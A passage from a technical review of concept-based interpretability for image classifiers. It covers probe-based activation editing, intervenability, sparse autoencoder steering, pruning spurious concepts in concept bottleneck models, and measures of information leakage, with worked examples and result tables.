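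With a linear probe and a single concept, the search moves the activations straight along the concept direction, because sideways movement would add distance without changing the probe's score. In the knee example, suppose the probe's score for "bone spur" is −1, or a probability of 27%. The radiologist says there is a spur, and the search stops at a score of 3, or 95%. This moves the activations 4 units along (0.8, 0.6), which adds 3.2 to $z_1$ and 2.4 to $z_2$, so the severity score rises by 3 × 2.4 = 7.2.

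When there are several concepts, $c'$ contains the user's answers for the concepts she corrected and the probe's readings for the rest. The search is therefore meant to keep the uncorrected concepts where they were. This protects only concepts on the list, and only to the extent that the probe can distinguish them.

Higher values of $\lambda$ made corrections more effective in the experiments, but they also moved the activations further from those the network normally produces. On synthetic data, the edited activations mostly stayed near the originals at $\lambda = 0.2$, while at 0.4 many lay outside their usual range. Marcinkevičs and colleagues used 0.8 by default, so some of their gains probably depend on activations that the network would never compute from a real input. On Animals with Attributes 2, corrections improved an unmodified network's predictions with Euclidean distance but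 slightly worsened them with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors.

### Intervenability, and training a network to respond

The same work gives a formal measure of intervenability. It is the average drop in label error that the edits produce:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, L_Y(r(z),\, y) - L_Y(r(z'),\, y) \,\big]$$

The average is over images and the corrections a user might make. If a correction lowers the error on an image from 0.9 to 0.5, that image contributes 0.4. A negative average means that corrections increase the error on average. For a concept bottleneck model, the predicted and corrected concept values replace $z$ and $z'$, so the measure applies to both kinds of network.

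Because this quantity is differentiable, training can raise it directly. The general fine-tuning objective combines the error on original and edited activations:

$$(1-\beta)\, L_Y(r(z),\, y) + \beta\, L_Y(r(z'),\, y)$$

Marcinkevičs and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and train only the layers after $z$, each time giving the network the true values of a random half of the concepts. The earlier layers do not change, so the probe stays valid and other programs can keep using the same activations.

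They tested the method on a synthetic dataset and six image collections: CUB (birds), Animals with Attributes 2, the general photo sets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and two sets of chest X-rays. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the language model GPT-3 proposed the concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, supplied the labels instead of people.

On most of these datasets, corrections improved even the unmodified networks, and fine-tuning made the corrections considerably more effective. On the synthetic data, even a validation set of 50 labelled examples produced a clear benefit. When Marcinkevičs and colleagues hid 90 of the 120 synthetic concepts, the ordinary network was more accurate than a bottleneck model, both before and after fine-tuning. On the bird dataset, however, the fine-tuned network was visibly less accurate than the original when nobody corrected it.

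The chest X-rays gave the most informative result. The larger dataset, MIMIC-CXR, contributed 54,276 images, one per patient. Software extracted 13 concepts, such as pneumonia and fracture, from the radiologists' reports, and the label was whether the report recorded any finding. Accuracy in the table is given as AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The post-hoc bottleneck is a concept layer and label predictor fitted onto the trained network.

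| Model | AUROC, concepts | AUROC, label without corrections | Effect of correcting concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network with probe | 0.743 | 0.789 | No improvement |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.744 | 0.765 | Smaller than for the fine-tuned network |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 0.707 | 0.801 | Slightly helpful, none or harmful |
| Network fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.744 | 0.808 | Clear improvement |

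By this measure, the probe read the concepts from the unmodified network about as well as the bottleneck model predicted them. On a second measure, which is more demanding for rare concepts, the probe scored only 0.170, while the bottleneck model scored 0.224. Yet entering the true concepts did not improve the unmodified network's predictions, even though an X-ray that shows pneumonia or a fracture almost by definition has a finding.

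The edits must have carried useful information about the concepts, because they helped the fine-tuned network, which has the same activations at that layer and goes through the same editing procedure. The original network's later layers did not turn that information into better predictions. Marcinkevičs and colleagues warn that edits are likely to be spurious when the probe predicts the concepts poorly, but an inaccurate probe would not explain why the edits helped only the fine-tuned network.

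Making concepts easier to read does not solve this problem. As a comparison, Marcinkevičs and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict the concepts as an additional output. On synthetic data with a complete concept list, this raised concept AUROC from 0.716 to 0.784. With the incomplete list, however, corrections helped the fine-tuned network less than they helped the unmodified one.

### Features found without labels

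A probe can find only the concepts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round and looks for recurring patterns first. It is a small network that learns to copy another network's activations through a much wider middle layer, in which only a few units may be active at once. In symbols, it computes a long list of features $s$ and rebuilds the activations from them:

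$$s = \sigma\big(E(z - u)\big), \qquad \hat{z} = D s + u$$

$E$ and $D$ are weight matrices, $u$ is a fixed offset, and $\sigma$ sets most features to zero. Each column of $D$ is a direction in the activations, so the autoencoder describes each image as a sum of a few of the many available directions. As a result, a feature often comes to represent one recognisable thing, such as bread or a lake. To steer with a feature, a user sets it to a high value, rebuilds the activations and passes them to the rest of the system.

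In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues tested how many of a sparse autoencoder's features are useful for steering. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on activations from CLIP's image encoder. A program named each feature by comparing the images that activate it with CLIP's scores for a list of words. They used the quality of the match as the feature's interpretability score.

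The steering test uses LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and receives its visual input from the same encoder. LLaVA is shown a blank white image and asked for a one-word description while one feature is set to a high value. The steering score is the similarity in meaning between the answer and the feature's name. For example, the feature named "dishwasher" produced the answer "dishwasher", but the feature named "file cabinet" produced "fax".

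Only 18.84% of the features scored above average on both measures, while 19.87% had a clear name but steered poorly. About 49% of the clearly named features steered better than average, compared with 41% of the others, so a clear name is a weak guide to whether a feature will work as a control. The cut-offs are averages, so features that fall below them may still have an effect. The steering score compares LLaVA's answer with the assigned name, so a feature with a strong effect but a wrong name also counts as a poor control. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on a reliable naming program.

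The autoencoder also missed many concepts that a user might want. It covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of two longer lists based on ImageNet, the collection it was trained on.

Kulkarni and colleagues address both problems with a concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder. They keep the 30,000 features with the highest combined scores, delete the rest, and add new units for the concepts on the user's list that the remaining features lack. They then train only the new units, with three objectives. The old features and new units together must rebuild the activations accurately. Each new unit must also match CLIP's score for its concept, so CLIP again replaces a human labeller. The third objective, meant to make the new units usable for steering, is that the concept encoder should produce the same concepts when given the rebuilt activations.

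The two autoencoders were compared on two versions of LLaVA and on UnCLIP, which generates a new image from an encoded one. The UnCLIP score is the similarity between the generated image and the 16 images that most activate the feature, so it can't be compared with the LLaVA scores.

| Steered model | Plain autoencoder, other features at zero | With concept units, other features at zero | Plain autoencoder, other features as for a white image | With concept units, other features as for a white image |
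|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| LLaVA-MORE | 0.179 | 0.192 | 0.177 | 0.189 |
| UnCLIP | 0.642 | 0.659 | 0.654 | 0.664 |

The gain in average steering score on LLaVA-1.5 comes from deleting weak features rather than from adding named ones. Kulkarni and colleagues used steering scores to decide which features to keep, so the average was almost bound to rise. With all other features set to zero, the new concept units average 0.231, below the 0.263 of the retained features. The new units still steer better than the average feature of the original autoencoder. They also have clearer names than the retained features, with an interpretability score of 0.323 against 0.238, and they let a user ask by name for a concept the original autoencoder lacked.

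These scores don't measure how steering would affect an ordinary photograph. The tests start from a blank image or with no other features, so the edit has nothing else to disturb. A user who wants to add "bread" to the description of a kitchen also needs to know whether the description will still include the oven.

### Why a readable concept may not be a working control

A probe is trained to predict a concept from activations, regardless of how later layers use them. In the knee example, suppose $z_1$ responds only to bone spurs and $z_2$ only to narrowing of the joint space. The severity score is $3z_2$, so spurs don't affect it. A probe with direction (1, 0) can still detect spurs perfectly, but moving the activations 4 units along that direction raises $z_1$ by 4 and leaves the severity score unchanged.

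The direction (0.8, 0.6) from the earlier calculation can arise if spurs and narrowing usually occur together in the probe's training images. Both activations then help to predict spurs, especially if each is noisy, so the probe gives weight to both. With this direction, the same "bone spur" edit raises the severity by 7.2. The whole effect comes from the change in $z_2$, which represents narrowing, but a user who watched only the final grade could not distinguish this from a network that relies on spurs.

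Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*. They define a direction for one concept as entangled with a second concept if images with the second concept score higher along it than images without. A direction labelled "striped" may therefore also encode "red". Kim and colleagues had already seen examples. When they sorted pictures of stripes along a direction learned from photographs of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits and ties.

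A direction's meaning also depends on the comparison images, which lack the concept. In a skin cancer application, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of these images could change the direction's meaning substantially, and that entangled concepts made the results uninterpretable. A direction can also encode the concept's position in the picture, so that it represents "stripes on the right" instead of stripes in general.

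Several kinds of evidence help to distinguish a concept that the network uses from one that a probe can merely read from its activations. The most direct evidence comes from changing the concept in the picture, as Kim and colleagues did when they removed the captions. This method does not rely on a probe, but it works only for concepts that can be changed without altering much else, and a bone spur is harder to remove from a picture than writing is.

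Editing the activations applies more widely, but the result can be hard to interpret. If inserting true concept values does not improve the predictions, the network may not use the concept, or it may already represent it correctly, in which case the true value adds little, as Marcinkevičs and colleagues note. The earlier test with false values helps to tell these cases apart. If false values have no effect either, the probed direction has no role in those predictions, though the network could still use the concept through another direction or layer. Nicolson and colleagues show that directions for the same concept in different layers can have different effects on the output, and recommend testing several layers.

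If an edit does change the answer, researchers still need to find out which part of the edit was responsible. Moving the activations equally far in random directions shows how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. Probes for related concepts can show whether those concepts moved as well, but only if the probes were trained on images in which the concepts vary separately. For the knees, that means X-rays with only spurs and others with only narrowing. Such images may be rare in hospital data, but the combinations are easier to control in synthetic data. Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Elements, in which researchers choose how colours, shapes and textures go together and which of them determine the label.

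Fine-tuning for intervenability trains the later layers to respond to the edits, so a strong response afterwards is evidence about the fine-tuned network, not about how the original reached its answers. That may be enough for a radiologist who wants a model she can correct, but an auditor who wants to know why a hospital's existing model made a particular mistake has to test the network before fine-tuning.

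## Editing or removing a concept for all images

When a model keeps making the same mistake, changing the model once is more practical than correcting each image. Suppose that every bed in the training photographs had a cat on it, and the model learned to treat cats as evidence of beds. A user could step in whenever the model misses a bed without a cat, but she would have to check every picture. She could instead change the model so that cats no longer count towards "bed". The simplest way is to cut the link between "cat" and "bed" in the finished model. This often fails, so researchers have also tried retraining the model after the cut, and arranging the network during training so that a later cut does less damage.

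### An editable layer on top of a trained network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed a model that makes such edits easy. They remove the final layer of a trained network and freeze the rest, which they call the backbone. They then find a concept direction for each concept on a list, using one of two methods. The first uses 50 pairs of example pictures per concept, which can come from a different dataset. The second uses CLIP's text encoder to turn the concept's name into a direction. It requires no labelled pictures and works well for everyday concepts such as "thorns", but is less reliable for specialist ones such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

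For an image with activations $z$, the score of concept $i$ is the projection of $z$ onto that concept's direction $v_i$:

$$s_i = \frac{z \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

A linear label predictor computes the final label from these scores. Its training objective adds a penalty on the weights $w$ to the usual label error:

$$L_Y(w^\top s + b,\; y) + \frac{\lambda}{kK}\Big(\alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + (1-\alpha)\lVert w \rVert_2^2\Big)$$

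Here $k$ is the number of concepts and $K$ is the number of labels. With $\alpha$ at 0.99, nearly all of the penalty falls on the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. This makes the predictor sparse, so each label depends on a fairly short list of concepts that a person can read.

The loss of accuracy depends on how well the concepts suit the task. For telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, a model using eight concepts had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with a list of 170 general visual concepts. To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid version with a second linear predictor, which uses the activations directly to correct for what the concepts miss. The hybrid reached 68.0%, but editing its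 concept weights does not change the second predictor's effect on the label.

To edit the model, a user sets the weight between one concept and one label to zero, which is called pruning. "Cat" then stops counting towards "bed" but can still count towards other labels. Pruning also lowers the total weight behind "bed", which puts it at a disadvantage against the other labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore test a version that rescales the remaining positive weights to restore the original total. If $P$ is the set of pruned concepts and $R$ the set that remains, each remaining weight becomes

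$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i\left(1 + \frac{\lVert w_P \rVert_1}{\lVert w_R \rVert_1}\right)$$

Suppose "bed" has a weight of 3 for "cat" and 2 for "pillow". Pruning "cat" leaves only the "pillow" weight, and rescaling raises it from 2 to 2 × (1 + 3/2) = 5.

### Beds with cats, then beds with dogs

MetaShift is a collection of photographs of objects, sorted by what else appears in them, which lets researchers create a chosen spurious correlation. In one test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the model had to distinguish airplanes, beds, cars, cows and keyboards. Every bed in the training pictures came with a cat, and every bed in the test pictures came with a dog. In each of ten such tests, the researchers pruned the concept they knew to be misleading. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on pictures like those in the test, which users often don't have.

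| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| Hybrid with bypass | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

Pruning and rescaling together achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning, without any new data. The hybrid gained less, probably because its second predictor still carried information about the pruned concept. The effect varied widely between tests. Accuracy rose only from 0.68 to 0.72 for beds that moved from cats to dogs, and did not change for beds that moved from dogs to cats. For cars that moved from cats to dogs, it rose from 0.62 to 0.84, as much as with fine-tuning.

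Most of the average gain came from rescaling, so it calls for some caution. The test had 50 pictures per label, and most of the individual results are multiples of 1/50, so the figures appear to cover only the label whose pictures had changed. Raising the remaining weights for "bed" makes the model more likely to answer "bed", which helps on pictures of beds even if it causes mistakes on other pictures.

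In a second experiment, the same team reported accuracy on all five labels, and the side effects look small. Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for a label and chose which to prune, without being told what the spurious correlation was. They took about 34 seconds per model and pruned between three and four concepts. On average over nine tests, accuracy on the affected label rose from 0.620 to 0.719, while pruning the same number of concepts at random lowered it slightly. In the test where every training image of a bed included a dog, accuracy on beds rose from 0.72 to 0.83. Overall accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points in that test. The gain on beds alone would have raised it by 2.2, so the other labels lost little accuracy.

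### The 2026 reproduction

Later results were much less favourable to pruning. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) repeated six of the MetaShift tests with a sparse linear model that used about ten concepts per label, and compared it with their own nonlinear model. They report accuracy over all five labels, so their results are not directly comparable with the 2022 figures.

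| Change from training to test | Linear, before | Linear, pruned | Hoeffding, before | Hoeffding, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beds: cats to dogs | 0.906 | 0.764 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| Beds: dogs to cats | 0.918 | 0.774 | 0.902 | 0.880 |
| Tables: books to cats | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.786 |
| Tables: books to dogs | 0.800 | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Tables: cats to dogs | 0.822 | 0.772 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
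| Tables: dogs to cats | 0.832 | 0.772 | 0.836 | 0.780 |
| Average | 0.850 | 0.781 | 0.848 | 0.831 |

In the first row, pruning reduced the linear model's accuracy on beds from 0.78 to zero, while its accuracy on the other labels stayed the same or rose. Bénard and colleagues conclude that the model had relied entirely on the cat shortcut to recognise beds.

That may be too strong, because the loss of the concept's weight could produce the same result. If "cat" supplied much of the total score for "bed", removing it could put "bed" behind the other labels in every picture, even when pillows still provided useful evidence. The 2022 study rescaled the weights to prevent this, but the reproduction reports only pruning without rescaling. In another experiment, Bénard and colleagues observe that removing concepts from a model with few concepts leaves it badly calibrated, so its scores for different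 labels are no longer in proportion.

That experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of CUB photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. In the training images, waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land. When Bénard and colleagues removed the background concepts from their nonlinear model, its accuracy for landbirds on water rose from 58% to 98%. But its accuracy for waterbirds fell from 89% to 36% on water and from 35% to 12% on land. The edited model mostly answered "landbird" more often, and was no better at telling the birds apart.

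The nonlinear alternative replaces each weight with a curve. The score for label $\ell$ is

$$b_\ell + \sum_j h_{\ell j}(\hat{c}_j)$$

where $h_{\ell j}$ shows how much concept $j$ contributes at each of its possible values. To obtain the curves, Bénard and colleagues first train gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. An algorithm then splits the trees' combined output into separate contributions from each concept, using a mathematical result called the Hoeffding decomposition. The procedure drops concepts that explain little of the variation in the score, and refits the rest with curves that, where the data show a clear trend, may only rise or only fall. Pruning a concept sets its curve to zero everywhere.

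Many of these curves are flat at low values, rise steeply around the point where the concept becomes recognisable, and then level off. A straight line fits this shape badly, so a linear model tends to compensate by using other, correlated concepts. In theory, a concept that adds no information of its own has no effect in the decomposition. Results on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, are consistent with this. When Bénard and colleagues pruned clearly irrelevant concepts, such as "horse's foot" for frogs, the linear model's accuracy fell from 0.964 to 0.851, while the Hoeffding model's fell only from 0.962 to 0.951. The comparison somewhat favours the Hoeffding model, because they removed 5 concepts from it and 13 from the linear model.

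On MetaShift, the Hoeffding model's average accuracy after pruning was 0.831, which was 0.050 above the linear model's but lower than before pruning. In the test where tables appeared with cats instead of dogs, it lost almost as much accuracy as the linear model. The edit was meant to help the models recognise beds and tables alongside different animals, but on average it helped neither model. The Hoeffding model's answers may have changed little because it never relied much on the pruned concept, or because other concepts continued to carry the same information.

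### Why a deleted concept can keep its influence

Deleting "cat" removes one score from the calculation, but the backbone still responds to cats, and that response may affect other scores. Suppose the backbone has two activations and the direction for "cat" is (1, 0). The direction for "pillow" is (0.6, 0.8), because many example pictures of pillows also showed cats. If a cat moves the activations by one unit along (1, 0), the cat score rises by 1 and the pillow score by 0.6. With the earlier weights of 3 and 2, the cat adds 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 to the score for "bed". Deleting "cat" removes the 3 but leaves the 1.2 from "pillow".

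After pruning, the cat still adds 1.2 through the pillow score. Rescaling raises the pillow weight to 5, which increases the cat's contribution to 3.0, over two thirds of its original effect. Yet the list of weights now shows no link between cats and beds, so a user would discover the remaining influence only by testing the edited model on beds with and without cats.

Retraining can also give weight to a substitute concept that had no effect before. When two concepts carry nearly the same information, a sparse predictor usually gives most of the weight to the more useful one and little or none to the other, so someone who inspects the weights sees only the first. If she deletes it and retrains on the same pictures, using the background still lowers the training error, and the predictor shifts weight to the second concept.

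*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reports that a post-hoc bottleneck model trained on Waterbirds came to rely on new background concepts after others were removed. Before editing, the model's five most important concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After the researchers removed the marked background concepts and retrained the model in the ordinary way, the top five included "bamboo" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Both were still available to the model because they were on the concept list and nobody had marked them for removal. People often mark only the concepts a model visibly uses, so a second round of removal may be needed. Even that cannot remove background information carried by concepts whose names don't suggest it.

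### Retraining against the shortcut

CBDebug, a method from Enouen and Galhotra, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. A person looks at the model's concepts and marks those that should play no part in the decision, such as "beach" for a bird classifier. She does not need to label any images. She sees each concept as a name or, in a model called PIP-Net, as image patches that activate it strongly. CBDebug removes the marked concepts from the label predictor but keeps their scores for every training image, to record how strongly each image shows them.

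It then gives each image a weight so that these scores no longer predict the label. To do this, it makes a copy of the data in which the labels are randomly shuffled, which breaks the link between background and bird. A classifier $\eta$ learns to estimate the probability that a given combination of label $y$ and concept scores $v$ comes from the shuffled copy. The weight of image $i$ is

$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1 - \eta(y_i, v_i)}$$

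Suppose there are 50 waterbirds, 45 on water and 5 on land, and 50 landbirds, 5 on water and 45 on land. After shuffling, each of the four combinations has about 25 images. A waterbird on land is then five times as common in the shuffled copy as in the real data, so it gets a weight of 25/5 = 5. A waterbird on water gets 25/45, or about 0.56. Each combination now has a total weight of 25, so the background no longer helps to predict the bird.

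A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters some images with low weights. For example, it may blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water, keeping the label "waterbird". CBDebug then retrains the model on the weighted and altered images. This changes the whole network in PIP-Net but only the linear label predictor in the post-hoc model.

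Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts in the main experiment. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, which for Waterbirds is the combination of bird and background on which the model is least accurate. The MetaShift task here was to tell cats from dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the misleading cue, so the results don't apply to the bed tests.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
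|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% | 52.4% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 13.9% | 55.0% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% | 53.3% | 84.4% |
| Reweighting without altered images | 74.2% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% | 57.3% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts without retraining helped PIP-Net a little but damaged the post-hoc model. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts and can rely on those that remain, while the post-hoc model has only 10 to 30. Ordinary retraining repaired the damage but did little more on three of the four tasks. Gains were larger when retraining also made the shortcut less useful. After CBDebug, the top concepts on Waterbirds all described birds.

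For the post-hoc model, reweighting alone did better on Waterbirds than the full method, but both results varied by about 15 percentage points between sessions, so this is weak evidence that reweighting alone is better. The students agreed on only about half of the named concepts, compared with 98% of the image patches on Waterbirds.

Raising accuracy on the worst-performing group can lower average accuracy. In one test on celebrity faces, the task was to tell blonde from dark hair without using gender as a cue, and a language model, rather than a person, marked the concepts. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much mistakes in the rare group matter.

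Retraining also needs the original training images, which pruning does not, and reweighting needs at least a few images that break the pattern. In the bed tests of 2022, every training bed had a cat, so there would have been no catless beds to weight more heavily, and CBDebug would have had to rely on altered images. CBDebug also removes a concept for the whole task. It is not designed for cases where "cat" is misleading for one label but legitimate evidence for another. Pruning a single weight can handle those cases.

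### Reserving a place for a concept during training

The edits so far start from a network trained without any plan to remove concepts later. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) instead decide in advance which concept they may want to remove and train the network to represent it in a known place. They have tested this only on a small autoencoder that processes single colours, not photographs. It compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five internal numbers and is trained to reproduce the colour from those.

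The concept they chose to control was "red". They scale the internal numbers $z$ so that the vector always has length 1, and choose a fixed direction $v$ for red, here the first axis. Whenever a training example has the label "red", the objective adds a penalty of

$$1 - z \cdot v$$

which is zero when the example lies exactly on the chosen direction. Another term discourages the colours from bunching together. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had a "red" label, and the researchers made the labels deliberately unreliable. In the first network described below, the researchers also labelled about 108 examples as vibrant colours and drew them towards the first two axes. This made the arrangement easier to read but was not necessary for controlling red. The network arranged the unlabelled colours by itself.

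To suppress red in the finished network, they subtract the part of $z$ that points along $v$:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot v)\,v$$

This leaves the weights unchanged, so a user can switch it off. In the best model, the mean squared error for pure red rose from 0.00 to 0.28, while lime, purple, black, grey and white were unaffected. Replacing red with middle grey would have made each of the three colour values wrong by 0.5, giving an error of 0.25, so almost nothing of the red remained. Similar colours were damaged in proportion to the square of their similarity to red, so suppressing red also damages orange to some extent.

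Permanent deletion sets all the weights that write to or read from the first axis to zero. In the same model, this raised the error for red by 0.33, but it also raised the error for cyan, the opposite of red, by 0.34. Training had pulled red towards the axis but had not prevented the model from representing other colours along it. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post that summarises the work, concludes that anchoring a concept is enough to suppress it, but that deleting it without affecting other concepts requires an axis reserved for it.

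Fraser and Wielopolski therefore trained a second network with five internal numbers and extra penalties that push all examples off the red axis. The penalties need no additional labels. They are strong early in training and weaken later, so that red can occupy the cleared space. Deletion then raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan and the other tested colours intact. This is close to the error of one third expected if the network replaced red with a random colour.

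These results come from the most selective of 60 trained networks. The researchers measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the network's error on that colour, where 1 is perfect. Across the runs, suppression scored 0.95 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Deletion was less dependable, averaging 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Anyone relying on deletion would therefore have to check how well it worked on their particular network.

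It is uncertain how far this would carry over to photographs. The penalty for red is lowest when an example lies entirely on the red axis. That suits a single colour, but the representation of a picture of a cat on a bed has to include the bed as well. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest a weaker pull, or a group of several axes, for more complex concepts. The repulsion terms keep other things off the reserved axis, but they do not stop a larger network from also representing cats elsewhere, through features such as fur or ears, and those features would remain after the axis was deleted.

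## Information that travels outside the concept labels

Deleting the concept "cat" from a model may not remove the influence of cats, because the score for "pillow" can also respond to them. This leakage also occurs in unedited models, including those that predict every concept correctly. It matters for control because overwriting a concept's value also replaces information that the concept's name doesn't describe.

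### A correct concept that gives away the label

Suppose that a concept and a label are independent fair coin flips, so that knowing one does not help to predict the other. A model returns these values for the concept:

| | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Concept absent | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If values above 0.5 count as "present", the concept accuracy is 100%. But each of the four values occurs with only one label, so anyone who sees the exact value knows the label. The mutual information between the true concept and the label is zero, but between the concept value and the label it is 1 bit, because seeing the value reduces the label's entropy from 1 bit to zero.

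When a user confirms that the concept is present, she replaces 0.7 or 0.9 with 1. This removes the extra bit of information, because she enters 1 whichever label is correct. A label predictor that relied on the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 can then do no better than chance.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines two forms of leakage. Leakage into the final label means that the concept value $\hat{C}_i$ tells more about the label $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

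$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Leakage between concepts means that the value tells more about some other concept $C_j$ than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

If the second coin had decided whether the bird has a striped chest, the same four numbers would show leakage between concepts. In either case, only information beyond what the concept itself provides counts as leakage. A hooked beak is real evidence about a bird's species, so a beak value should carry some information about the label.

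### Leakage when the encoder never sees the label

Joint training encourages leakage because extra information in the concept values lowers the label error. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage also occurs in sequential training, where the encoder learns the concepts before the label predictor is trained.

In one experiment, the task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so neither concept appeared in any picture, and a predictor given the true concept labels could do no better than a 50% guess. A label predictor trained on the encoder's concept probabilities was still right 69% of the time.

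Mahinpei and colleagues attribute this to how a classifier forms a probability. The probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it preserves some information about how the images are arranged relative to one another. The "is a 4" probabilities had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' first principal component, which is the weighted sum of pixels that varies most across the data. That component alone can distinguish odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

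Even meaningless concepts can help predict the label. In another test, the same team drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined a "concept" as being on one side of a boundary. With 100 such concepts, the yes-or-no answers predicted odd or even with 78% accuracy, and the encoder's probabilities reached 92%. By the definitions above, only the difference of 14 percentage points is leakage, since the answers themselves carry the rest. But because random concepts reached 78%, good label accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts in a long list are relevant.

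Leakage increases when the concept list is incomplete. In a synthetic example with three independent yes-or-no concepts, the label was 1 if at least two were present. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can predict the label with at most 75% accuracy, because the two agree half the time, which determines the label, and otherwise the label depends on the third. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts exceeded 90% accuracy. Each of its two values predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a value without leakage.

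### Estimating leakage

In the coin example, counting the four values is enough to measure the leakage. Real concept values are continuous and there may be a hundred of them, so researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of images. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn the first definition into a score between 0 and 1:

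$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

The coin example scores (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. Their score for leakage between concepts first divides the mutual information of two quantities $a$ and $b$ by an average of their entropies, so that different pairs can be compared:

$$r(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

The score is the amount by which $r$ is higher for two predicted concepts than for the same two true concepts, or zero if it is not higher:

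$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; r(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

They estimate the quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points and average each score over the concepts.

Accuracy alone can miss large differences in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, giving concept supervision a tenth as much weight in one as in the other. Both predicted all the concepts and labels correctly. But when given the true concept values, the model with weaker supervision fell 67 percentage points short of a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other had no shortfall. The leakage scores clearly separated the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the label leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for the 3D shapes, and was 0.72 for the birds. The score is therefore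 useful for comparing models, but a weak predictor of any one model's shortfall.

An older measure, the oracle impurity score, is less stable. It trains a small network for each pair of concepts to predict one true concept from the other's value. Parisini and colleagues found that repeated evaluations of the same model gave widely different results. They also found scores well above zero for models that pass only 0s and 1s to an independently trained label predictor, a design they treat as free of leakage by construction.

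A third approach considers all the concepts together. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the information that the concept values add once the true concepts are known:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together, then compare the errors. This can reveal leakage that a simple difference hides, as the chain rule for mutual information shows:

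$$I(\hat{c}; y) - I(c; y) = I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) - I(y; c \mid \hat{c})$$

The last term is the information about the label that the concept values lose because they are inaccurate. If a value is often wrong and also leaks information, the two terms can cancel, making the difference on the left zero.

The conditional measure depends heavily on the two classifiers. Makonnen and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with controlled amounts of leakage. The estimates usually rose and fell with the true amount, but their size depended on the type of classifier, the noise and the number of examples. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for mutual information. Gradient-boosted trees gave the most reliable results.

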